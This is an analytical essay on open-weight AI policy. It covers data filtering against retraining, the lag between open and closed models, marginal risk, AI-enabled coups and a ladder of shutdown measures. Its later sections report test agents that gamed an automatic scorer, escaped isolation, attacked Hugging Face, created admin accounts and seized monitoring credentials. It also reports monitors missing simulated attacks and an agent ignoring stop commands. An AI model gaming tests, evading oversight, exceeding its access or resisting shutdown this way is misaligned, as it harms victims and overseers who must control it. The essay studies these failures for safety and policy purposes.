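A full release includes the training data, training code and documentation as well as the weights. Outsiders can then repeat the training and see how it produced the model, which they can't do with the weights alone. Most models called "open source" don't include all of this. The developer keeps control only of what it hasn't published.

Publicly owned compute provides machines instead of a model. A university that can't afford servers has little use for free weights, so a government may buy chips and share out time on them. The Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer, for example, runs Kimi K2.6. The public owner can refuse a job, end an allocation or switch the machines off, but users of open weights can still take them elsewhere. Public compute therefore gives the state some control over how people use open models, so it won't reassure people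 who mainly fear the state.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a company can publish a closed model's weights at any time but can't withdraw them afterwards. Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise, wrote the framework with Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open GLM models. Z.AI publishes weights itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate this problem.

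Releasing a model openly is hard to undo partly because there are so many copies. When Casper and colleagues wrote, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If OpenAI had found the same fault in it as in GPT-4o, it could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. Hugging Face could also have removed the page, which would have made the model harder to find. Neither step would have affected the copies people already had.

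The safeguards don't reliably stay with the copies either. Filters are separate programs, and whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. A model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is in its weights, but further training can remove it. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open models, some with added defences, and found that tampering could defeat every model's safeguards while leaving its abilities largely intact. Fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens refusals too, so a hospital that adapts an open model to its own records might lose some of the original protections without noticing.

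It is also harder to know whom to order to stop running an open model, because anyone with suitable hardware can run one, whereas a closed model has a known operator. However, the largest open models need at least one server per copy, and many users will rent that capacity from companies within a court's jurisdiction. An order to those companies could cut ordinary use considerably. It would do much less against a criminal group or a foreign ministry with its own servers, and those are the users a government would most want to stop.

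Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because, they say, no substantial evidence shows that open release makes it worse. That may be right about how likely an incident is, but it has little bearing on recovery. They do accept that an open-weight developer needs a larger margin of safety and should begin taking extra caution at a lower level of capability than a closed developer would, because it can't correct a release decision afterwards.

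### Can developers make open models resist retraining?

If a developer can't recall a model, it can try to publish one that never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without documents related to biological threats. A keyword search flagged about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The strictest filter discarded everything flagged, while a milder one used a small AI classifier to keep harmless documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

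The filtered models did much worse on a public set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, they then retrained the models on relevant text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The filtered models resisted this retraining more than ten times longer than models given safeguards only after the main training.

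This was an advance, but O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge its limits. A filtered model can still use dangerous information it is given, for example through a search tool. No defence they tried withstood every combination of attacks. Their models were small, and most of the tests were multiple-choice. Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text. Casper and colleagues add that it may not be suitable for preventing hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge.

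The more serious doubt is that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard may cost very little. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it would take less than $100 of computing. This estimate assumes that 10,000 training steps are enough to restore the lost knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues reported only that their models resisted up to that point, so the true cost could be higher. The difference is unlikely to matter, because anyone who can run 10,000 steps can run a few thousand more.

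Good data may be a bigger obstacle than chips. The set of documents and questions that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and it was a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous data. The estimate of under $100 assumes that an attacker already has suitable data.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), experimented on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. Researchers usually publish the weights of such models. The team removed viral proteins from the training data of models with up to 3 billion weights. This reduced performance on viral proteins, more so in the larger models, but hardly changed performance on other proteins. Retraining on the missing data then restored almost all of the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for the largest model.

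In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to further limit what models learn about an unwanted subject by removing individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. For a model of 1.8 billion weights, this cut the efficiency of training on the subject by a factor of 7,000, and the effect grew with the size of the model. That figure measures how poorly a model learns the subject from filtered data. It doesn't show how long it would take someone to teach the model the subject by supplying the missing material.

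Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out documents on a subject and also trained the model to be worse at it. Ordinary training steps adjust the weights so that the model predicts text better. After every 50 of these, they added one that made the model predict some of the removed documents worse. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. In a model with about 1 billion weights, an attacker needed 20 times as much retraining text as with filtering alone, up from three times in their smallest model.

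Even after a twentyfold increase, the attacker needed only about 2.1 million tokens, or roughly a ten-thousandth of the text in the model's original training. These results suggest that resistance improves as models grow, though nobody has shown how far the trend continues. But even a thousandfold increase would only raise the cost of the attack from $80 to $80,000, which would deter a hobbyist but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

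Filtering is worth doing because it takes few resources and deters the least capable attackers, but it doesn't make a dangerous model safe to publish.

### How far open models trail closed ones

How much this matters depends on how capable open models are. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The gap was 8 points on an index that combines many tests of ability. In April, for example, Moonshot released the open Kimi K2.6, which scored about 152, and three days later OpenAI released the closed GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored about 159. The individual scores have wide margins of error. An October 2025 estimate of the lag was around three months.

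Hacking ability is a more direct measure of danger. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compared two leading Chinese open models with earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched one released five months before it. AISI also had both models attack simulated company networks, where a full attack takes many steps. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a closed model of similar age that was not at the frontier even when released.

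AISI puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This range fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a newer estimate, under 16 October, that GLM-5.3 trails the closed frontier by 6 to 7 months on cyber tests. Epoch AI and AISI use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again, but it does suggest that the four-month figure for general ability understates the lag in hacking.

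Suppose a closed model released in December 2026 shows a dangerous new skill. If open models still lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, an open model will have the same skill between April and July 2027. Even with a lag of 10 months, the longest AISI measured in 2025, people could download such a model by October. They may not need unusual hardware for long, because Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the frontier within a year.

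AISI treats the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to repair their systems. The time is useful only if people install the repairs. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

### What could break the inference

The lag is an average of past releases, and AISI warns against assuming it will continue. In April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Open developers might not be able to match them on the usual schedule.

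Later tests leave this unsettled. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed GLM-5.2 and judged it significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI then jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin. That margin may reflect a longer lag, or a short one during which the leading models improved quickly.

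The Decoder also suggests that distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, may help explain the result. If open developers depend on distilling closed models, closed developers could lengthen the lag by detecting and blocking it.

Open developers could also stop publishing, either by choice or because a government forbids it. Open models' lag behind closed ones depends on a handful of companies, most of them Chinese, which give away models that cost a great deal to train. Meta used to publish the weights of its leading Llama models, but Epoch AI lists its newer Muse Spark, along with some of Alibaba's Qwen models, as available only through an API. If these companies all stopped publishing, the lag would grow every month, although every model already published would remain in circulation.

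The lag would also shorten if someone stole a closed model's weights and posted them online, or if a leading closed developer decided to publish its best model. A theft would cut the lag for that model to however long the theft took. Measurements of the lag start when a closed model is released, so they leave out the time its developer had the capability in private.

On balance, a government would be unwise to plan on more than a year between the first closed model with a dangerous skill and the first open model with the same skill. The gap might be longer, but that would depend on companies the government may not control.

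### Training spread over many small sites

Anyone who runs an open model today depends on someone having trained it, usually in a large data centre. Howard argued in 2023 that this would not last, and that limits on training compute were therefore impossible to enforce. He wrote that people around the world could train a model together by connecting their computers over the internet, much as volunteers had done for scientific projects such as Folding@home. A government would have to police personal computers to prevent this.

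The main technical obstacle is slow communication. Chips that train a model together have to keep combining their updates to it, and a home or office connection is far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Newer methods reduce the traffic by having each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before sending the others a compressed summary of the changes.

People have trained working models this way. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect coordinated machines across three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights. Covenant-72B has 72 billion weights and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, in what its developers described in early 2026 as the largest run of this kind. Training takes roughly six operations per weight per token, so the run needed about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

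Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train the open model Kimi K2.5, about 12 times as many as were used for Covenant-72B. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is about 140 times Covenant-72B's total. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations is about 200 times that total.

Howard was therefore right that people can train sizeable models together over the internet, but so far wrong to conclude that limits on training compute are pointless. A limit near the frontier would still catch the models it is meant for, because their developers need large sites. A limit a hundred times lower would be much harder to enforce, because a network of small sites might exceed it without any one site looking unusual.

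## Does open access keep power from concentrating?

Many people who want developers to publish their models fear that a few companies and governments will otherwise gain power over everyone else. Howard made this argument in 2023 against proposals to license frontier models. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, shares the fear but attaches more conditions in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and *d/acc* (2025).

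### The argument for openness

Put as premises and a conclusion, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI may become so powerful that whoever has the best models gains a large advantage over everyone else.
2. People with the full model can do far more than people who use it through a restricted service.
3. Laws that restrict release leave the full models with a few companies, with governments, and with anyone who steals them.
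4. Groups with that much more power than everyone else tend to abuse it, and are hard to remove.
5. If many people have capable models, they can check one another and defend themselves, because most people want to build and protect.

Therefore developers should be free to publish capable models, and the law should regulate what people do with them.

Howard doesn't expect restrictions to keep models in a few hands. Weights are easy to copy, and in 2023 a leading model cost around $100 million to train, which he thought any very large company could afford. The "haves" would then include big companies, governments and organised crime, while people who obey the law would have only a chat page. This is a good argument against restrictions that thieves can get round, but it is hard to reconcile with the fear of monopoly, because power won't be very concentrated if weights leak that easily.

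Buterin gives a better reason to fear concentration. Even despots used to have limited attention and had to act through officials who didn't always obey, but AI could remove these limits. OpenAI was serving over 100 million customers with 500 employees in 2023, and Buterin fears that similar technology would let a political elite of 500 people control a whole country. An army of robots would also have no soldiers who might refuse an order. In online polls, he asked whether people would prefer a dangerous technology to be monopolised or delayed by ten years. Delay won easily on all three platforms and against all three possible monopolists, though the respondents were followers of a cryptocurrency pioneer and not a random sample.

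Howard would regulate the use of models but not their development, because he argues that a model only calculates numbers and can't hurt anyone until somebody uses it. He would make companies disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and require safety checks before some of these connections. The Hugging Face breach is a problem for this approach because it happened while OpenAI was testing its models, including one it had not yet released. Howard could reply that running an agent with tools already counts as use, but then rules on use would have to apply inside the laboratories, which is close to the regulation of development he opposed.

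He also thought there was plenty of time to learn, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative general AI by 2043 below 1%. The forecast may still be right, but it is a weak reason to wait, because three years later AI agents were breaking into companies that nobody had asked them to attack.

### The defender's case in July 2026

That break-in also gave supporters of openness their best example. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that Hugging Face found an autonomous agent attacking its systems with "tens of thousands of automated actions". According to the news site it-daily, leading American models refused to process the attack data because they couldn't tell defenders from attackers. The security team used a Chinese open model instead. Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were running with reduced safety restrictions.

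So the attacking models had fewer restrictions than the closed models available to the defenders. The software developer Simon Willison writes on his blog that the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, as saying that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere".

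The Trump administration contributed to this by making American companies limit their models' cybersecurity abilities as a condition of release, according to the technology newsletter Platformer. This is an example of the third premise, since officials and a few companies had decided what everyone else could use to defend themselves. But Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, notes the awkward result that an American company under attack from an American model got help from a Chinese one. Openness had made Hugging Face less dependent on American developers but more dependent on Chinese ones, at least for future models.

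One incident can't support the whole argument. The open model helped to analyse and contain the attack after it had got in. A closed model would have served just as well if its developer had given vetted security teams a version that accepted attack data. According to TechSpot, some researchers blame a misconfigured test environment for the breach. If they are right, better isolation at OpenAI would have prevented it, making wider access unnecessary.

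### Who promotes openness, and why

Delangue has a commercial interest in his conclusion. His company hosts open models, and he expects AI cybersecurity to become a huge market in which "probably open models will be kings", according to The Next Web. Still, he also asked OpenAI to publish the details of the hack and provide $100 million worth of compute for cyber defence, as ITPro reported in *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. He already had the open models but lacked enough machines to run them.

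Nvidia responded to the incident by launching the Open Secure AI Alliance, in which more than 40 companies and other organisations promise to develop and share open security tools. Platformer considers it mostly a lobbying effort against limits on open models. Nvidia sells chips both to people who run open models and to closed laboratories, so it gains when either group grows.

Meta's support for open access has varied with its interests. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024) that Meta could give its Llama models away because its business didn't depend on selling access to them. Meta has since withheld the weights of its Muse Spark model.

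Chinese developers probably have other reasons for publishing their models' weights. Many foreign companies hesitate to send their data to China, and American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy to serve customers. Publishing the weights avoids both problems, because foreign users can run the models on their own machines. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) also encourages open models, partly because they could become global standards, which would give them geostrategic value.

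Supporters of restrictions also have interests. Howard notes that many contributors to the 2023 white paper proposing licensing had connections to OpenAI and Google, which would have faced fewer competitors under such a scheme.

None of this makes the arguments wrong. But a company that publishes weights because it is profitable will stop when it no longer is, so openness that depends on such companies is a fragile protection against monopoly.

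### Races, and attack against defence

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that openness could make AI more dangerous by making the race between developers closer. He expected its short-term effects to be mostly good, but worried about the period around the arrival of very advanced AI. A developer that is only a month ahead can't spend six months making its system safer without losing its lead. Openness about code and science shortens leads, which makes the winner more likely to be a developer that skipped every safety measure that took time. Bostrom was more favourable to openness about safety methods and developers' goals.

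Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause, which now depends on its lead, fits this pattern. But open models probably add little to the pressure for now, because the leading closed developers are close behind one another and would still be racing if nobody published weights.

Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argue in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* that some models may be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They accept that open-source software has mostly done good, but its maintainers can fix a flaw by sending out an update. A dangerous model can do harm through other people's computers or through biology, where its developer can't issue a fix.

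They disagree with Howard mostly about his fifth premise, that defenders gain at least as much as attackers when everybody has the same model. Buterin doesn't assume this, and in *d/acc* he warns that spreading technology without strengthening defences leaves a constant risk of catastrophe wherever attack is easier than defence. It also lets somebody pose as the protector and stay in power permanently, so openness could lead to the concentration of power that its supporters fear.

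Buterin therefore wants to speed up defensive technology in particular, such as secure software, air filtering and faster vaccines. He cites Switzerland, whose mountains make it hard to invade and so help it manage without a strong central government. He also suggests making the owners of hacked equipment liable if an AI system uses it to cause a catastrophe, which would give every company a reason to improve its security. If the July attack had led to a catastrophe through Hugging Face's servers, that rule would have made Hugging Face liable for some of the damage.

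The balance differs by field. A software company can write one fix and send it to millions of machines overnight. Defending against a new virus means manufacturing a vaccine and giving it to people one at a time. With propaganda, people may not even agree on who the attacker is.

Even in software, giving attackers and defenders the same model doesn't make them equal. Suppose a system has 20 flaws, any of which would let an attacker in. Each search with the model has a 30% chance of finding each flaw, independently of other searches. The defender searches *d* times and repairs everything it finds, then the attacker searches *a* times. The chance of a break-in is 1 − [1 − 0.7<sup>*d*</sup>(1 − 0.7<sup>*a*</sup>)]<sup>20</sup>.

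| Defender's searches | Attacker's searches | Chance of a break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 1 | 16% |
| 10 | 10 | 43% |

The numbers are invented, and real searches would tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defender. But under these assumptions, the model barely helps a defender who can afford only one search. A bank might be able to afford thousands of searches, while a small hospital might not run any.

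### Marginal risk, with cyberattack as the example

Publishing a model that can help criminals doesn't necessarily make crime worse, because criminals may already have something as good. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what existing tools and closed models allow. Their test has six steps, shown here for a criminal group that wants to break into company networks.

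1. **Define the threat.** "Hacking" is too vague. The assessor has to say who would attack whom, and how the model would help. Here the group would use an open model to find flaws in companies' software and write programs that exploit them.
2. **Measure the existing risk.** Criminals can already use automatic scanners, published attack code and any closed model that will help them.
3. **List the existing defences.** Companies repair known flaws, monitor their networks and pay outsiders to report problems.
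4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The right comparison is between the group with the open model and the same group with everything in step 2. Comparing it with a group that has no tools would exaggerate the danger.
5. **Ask how easily defenders could deal with the added risk.** They may be able to use the same model to find the flaws first.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Two assessors who disagree can then see where they differ.

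Kapoor and colleagues found little marginal risk when they applied the test to automated searches for software flaws. Tools for finding flaws already existed, and defenders could use the new models too.

By late 2026 the fourth step looks weaker, because open models are only months behind closed ones at hacking and GLM-5.3 has cheaply turned security fixes into working attacks. That also weakens the fifth step, since each fix that defenders publish shows attackers where to look for the flaw.

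When a government tightens the rules for closed models, it increases both the risks and the benefits of open ones. If closed American models refuse to help with hacking, criminals have fewer alternatives, so an open model of the same ability adds more risk. It also helps defenders more, as Hugging Face found.

The benefit might still outweigh the added risk for a well-run company with plenty of compute, but the marginal risk of a release like GLM-5.3 is probably no longer low for organisations that repair their systems late or never. This is a judgement, since nobody has published a count of successful attacks that were possible with open models but would not have been with closed ones.

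The test can also miss the combined effect of successive releases. If each of ten releases made attacks 10% cheaper than the last, an assessor might pass every one as a small addition, even though together they would make attacks 65% cheaper. To catch this, regulators would need to compare each new release with the models available at some fixed earlier date, as well as with the previous model.

### How much power do free weights move?

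Publishing a model's weights doesn't distribute the chips, electricity, data and customers that anyone running the model also needs. The argument for openness depends on the model being the main source of power.

Suppose a university and the owner of the New Carlisle data centre have the same trillion-weight model. The university might run one copy, and the data centre tens of thousands. Both can get answers from the model, but only the data centre's owner can put the equivalent of a large workforce on a problem.

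Even with identical weights, richer users may also get better answers, because they can afford more computing power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites an OpenAI model whose score on a mathematics competition rose from about 20% to about 80% when it used more computing power per problem.

Howard's own account of Google supports a similar point. More users give Google more data, the data improves its models, and the better models attract more users. Google also designs its own chips and runs its own data centres. Such companies would keep all these advantages without licensing, which Howard blames for strengthening them.

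Open weights limit what AI providers can demand of their customers. If a provider raises its prices or closes an account, a company with suitable hardware can switch to an open model that is a few months behind. This shifts power away from AI companies, but mostly to organisations that can already afford servers or cloud bills.

The protection also depends on how much AI improves in a few months. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of a 40% chance that, in the four months after AI fully takes over AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as three recent years, roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT. The estimate is speculative, but if anything like it happened, an open model four months behind would be a poor substitute for the best one, so open weights would give the least protection at the time when exclusive access was most dangerous.

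### How a small group could use AI to seize power

Davidson and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over a country. They describe three ways a coup would become easier with AI systems that outperform the best human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking.

AI workers could be openly loyal to one leader. A dictator depends on soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but a leader who replaced them with obedient machines would no longer face that restraint. AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might tell its systems to make the next generation loyal to him, and each generation could pass that loyalty on until it reached systems that the army used. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves. Plotters wouldn't need to control every weapon, since a few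 battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup if they could stop other forces from intervening.

Open weights help mainly against exclusive access, and only if the published model is nearly as good as the best one. They might also let outsiders look for secret loyalties, although a company that wanted to hide one would be unlikely to publish the model that contained it. Open weights do nothing to stop a robot army that obeys the president, because citizens with even an excellent chatbot can't take the place of soldiers who refuse to fire.

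For these reasons Davidson and colleagues rely mostly on dividing control. They want armies to buy AI from several suppliers, so that one secret loyalty can't affect every system, and they want no one person to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. They also want independent auditors to have enough access to check models for secret loyalties. Company boards, legislatures and courts should oversee AI projects, and contracts should let both companies and governments veto dangerous uses.

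They would also share access, but to different degrees for different abilities:

| Ability | Who should have access |
|---|---|
| Military | Not the public; several government bodies oversee its development and use |
| Hacking | First the people who secure critical systems, then a wider group |
| AI research | Employees and outside auditors |
| Strategy and planning | Usually the public; otherwise auditors, all political parties and foreign governments |

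Giving access to the newest systems to people who can act on what they find does more to prevent a coup than releasing open weights. Unlike open weights, this access can also be withdrawn if something goes wrong. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They think some would survive, such as government oversight of a private company, because the company's leaders can't abolish it on their own.

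Davidson and colleagues see drawbacks in both openness and central control. A single national AI project could protect its model weights better and would have no domestic rivals to race against, but they think it would greatly increase the danger of a coup. They would avoid such a project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

Howard would probably object that somebody has to decide who counts as a trusted defender. A government could leave its critics off the list, and a company could leave off its competitors. Even a list drawn up in good faith would probably favour banks and ministries over the contractor who looks after a village clinic's computers. Public admission rules and a right of appeal would reduce the problem, as would having several developers run separate schemes, so that anyone refused by one could apply to another.

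Developers could also give security teams a model first and publish its weights once repairs are in place. The lag between closed and open models already gives defenders some time, but only if they can use the closed model in the meantime, which Hugging Face could not do in July.

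## What can be switched off before the electricity?

Nobody can recall a downloaded model, but a model on known machines has an operator who can usually stop it without cutting the power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a Brown University white paper, arranges the options in six steps. Disconnecting the site from the grid comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive measure.

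### The shutdown ladder

The actors and weaknesses in this table come from Colgan and colleagues. The speeds and losses are rough estimates for an operator that has prepared.

| Rung | Who acts | How fast | What is lost | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | Developer, or the firm using the system | Minutes, if automatic | Staff time | The system hides its activity, or nobody watches closely |
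| 2. Revoking credentials and network access | Developer or cloud provider | Minutes for known accounts, days for the rest | The agent's work, and other programs that share its accounts | The agent has credentials that nobody knows about |
| 3. Stopping the model | Developer | Minutes to days | The service, for all its users | Copies are running on other people's machines |
| 4. Closing the facility | Data centre operator | Hours, or longer with a court order | Everything else in the building | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised |
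| 5. Compelled network disconnection | Companies that carry or exchange internet traffic, and the site's landlord | Hours at best | Every tenant's connection | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are unsuitable or untested |
| 6. Grid disconnection | Utility, grid operator or government | Depends on backup power | Power to the site, and perhaps to its neighbours | Backup power takes over, or the system uses machines abroad |

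Monitoring doesn't stop anything by itself, but somebody has to notice a problem before they can use the other measures. Revoking credentials is the most precise measure, because it can stop one agent and leave the rest of a service running. Salesforce's subsidiary MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt anything from a single request to a customer's whole account, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. The company says the shutdown works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the credentials the product manages, but an agent may have found others.

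A provider can quickly stop a model that customers reach through one service. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone after a government directive. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) cites a report that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic restored the public model worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive.

The fourth and fifth rungs affect people who have nothing to do with the system. Many companies rent space for their servers in shared buildings called colocation centres, so closing a centre would stop every tenant's machines. Compelled disconnection would leave the machines running but unable to reach anything outside. That would preserve evidence, but different companies may own a large site's connections, and an official would have to contact each company.

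Colgan and colleagues give four reasons why the earlier rungs might fail. The developer may be unwilling to act, or unable to. The system may have turned the developer's credentials and monitoring against the developer. Or people may not agree quickly enough that they have lost control. A capable system could cause all four failures together by deceiving or pressuring the people in charge.

In the paper's example, a mid-sized firm licenses a closed model, retrains it for commercial hacking work and runs it as an agent on rented machines. The agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, creates new accounts under the firm's name and gives the firm false logs. The developer can't stop the agent, because the licence gives it no control over the retrained model or the machines. Nobody has a complete list of the agent's credentials, so the firm can't revoke them all.

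### The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

The best-documented real case got no further than the third rung. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and of a research model it didn't intend to release. It ran them as agents on isolated virtual computers, with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved, some of which may have had no solution.

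The agents were supposed to work separately, but they improvised a message board. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's request and identified about 1,200 agents on the board, 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents had already found a way to produce the test's answers without doing the tasks properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so they could get it to accept those answers.

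These dates come from OpenAI's technical report and, for the attack itself, from Hugging Face's reconstruction, as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
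| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the affected software offline and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and rebuild the message board |
| 9–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face |
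| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |

Hugging Face stopped the attack on its systems without knowing who was responsible. The agents had spread through several groups of its machines over a weekend. On Monday 13 July its security team cut off network access, and the agents' last recorded action came at 14:14 UTC. The company revoked the stolen credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and informed the police. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company still could not identify the model the attacker had used. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

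By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hugging Face could use only the first two rungs, which were enough to protect it. But the agents were still running at OpenAI, where they spent the next six days breaking further into the company's internal systems. Perez points out that stopping a system in one place may leave it active elsewhere. Axios reports that the agents eventually gained access to 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. That comes close to the case Colgan and colleagues fear, in which a system turns the developer's monitoring against the developer.

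OpenAI's experience also shows why it is hard to revoke credentials completely. It revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, but three days later the agents were back on the internet. On 20 July its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created.

OpenAI could also stop the models themselves, but finding every copy took time. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked the weights. On 25 July it stopped all remaining training and use of the model, and on 29 July it shut down a version it had missed. A research laboratory may have many versions of a model in different experiments, so withdrawing them can take longer than closing a public service.

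Nobody needed the last three rungs, because OpenAI controlled the models and was willing to stop them. Hugging Face had thought the attacker might be using an open model. If it had been, Hugging Face's defence would have worked equally well, but no developer could have shut the agents down, and they could have moved on to another victim.

### Emergency procedures at the developers

OpenAI had a way to stop the test. The responders to the alert of 27 June traced the activity to the test and the message board but let it continue. Perez describes the same failure with a much simpler machine. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. People walked past for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later.

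In June, OpenAI staff needed a reason to stop the test, but the company has since changed that default. Automated monitors now read the reasoning that models write out as they work, and page staff about dangerous behaviour. For the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This rule is better, but it might not have changed the decision on 27 June. The alert that day was real, and the responders misjudged how serious it was. The rule would have helped only if the alert had counted as severe and "we know what this is" had not been enough to treat it as a false alarm.

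Thirty minutes is also long compared with how fast the agents worked. In OpenAI's timeline for 11 July, agents posted working credentials on the message board 26 minutes after the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face production server. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. But it had improved that monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weaker evidence of how the monitoring would handle an unfamiliar one.

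OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the company by type of task or agent, and a system to end a test automatically if the people it pages don't respond. It has isolated risky work more tightly from the internet, and is setting clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It also paused some training of its newest models. At the end of August, its largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, at what the company called significant cost.

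The investment in tools fits Perez's study of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop would have been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means to do it, while economic and informational harms more often continued because nobody had the legal authority to intervene. The exact figures are uncertain because two language models classified the incidents.

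OpenAI eventually aims for fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. That would remove the delay while people decide, but the monitor would have to be very accurate. If it checked 100,000 runs a day and wrongly stopped one in 10,000, it would interrupt ten harmless runs every day, and researchers would soon want to make it less sensitive.

A less sensitive monitor misses more misbehaviour. Anthropic tested its own monitoring against 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitor missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight of the 40 every time. METR also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several previously unknown weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. These tests were meant to be hard, so ordinary misbehaviour may be easier to catch. But shutdown procedures have to work in hard cases too, and a procedure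 that depends on an alert won't start if the monitor misses the attack.

### Do models resist being shut down?

Telling an agent to stop is less reliable than cutting off its access. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, whose job at Meta is to make AI agents behave as intended, had her own agent keep deleting her emails in bulk after she repeatedly told it to stop. She had to stop it manually.

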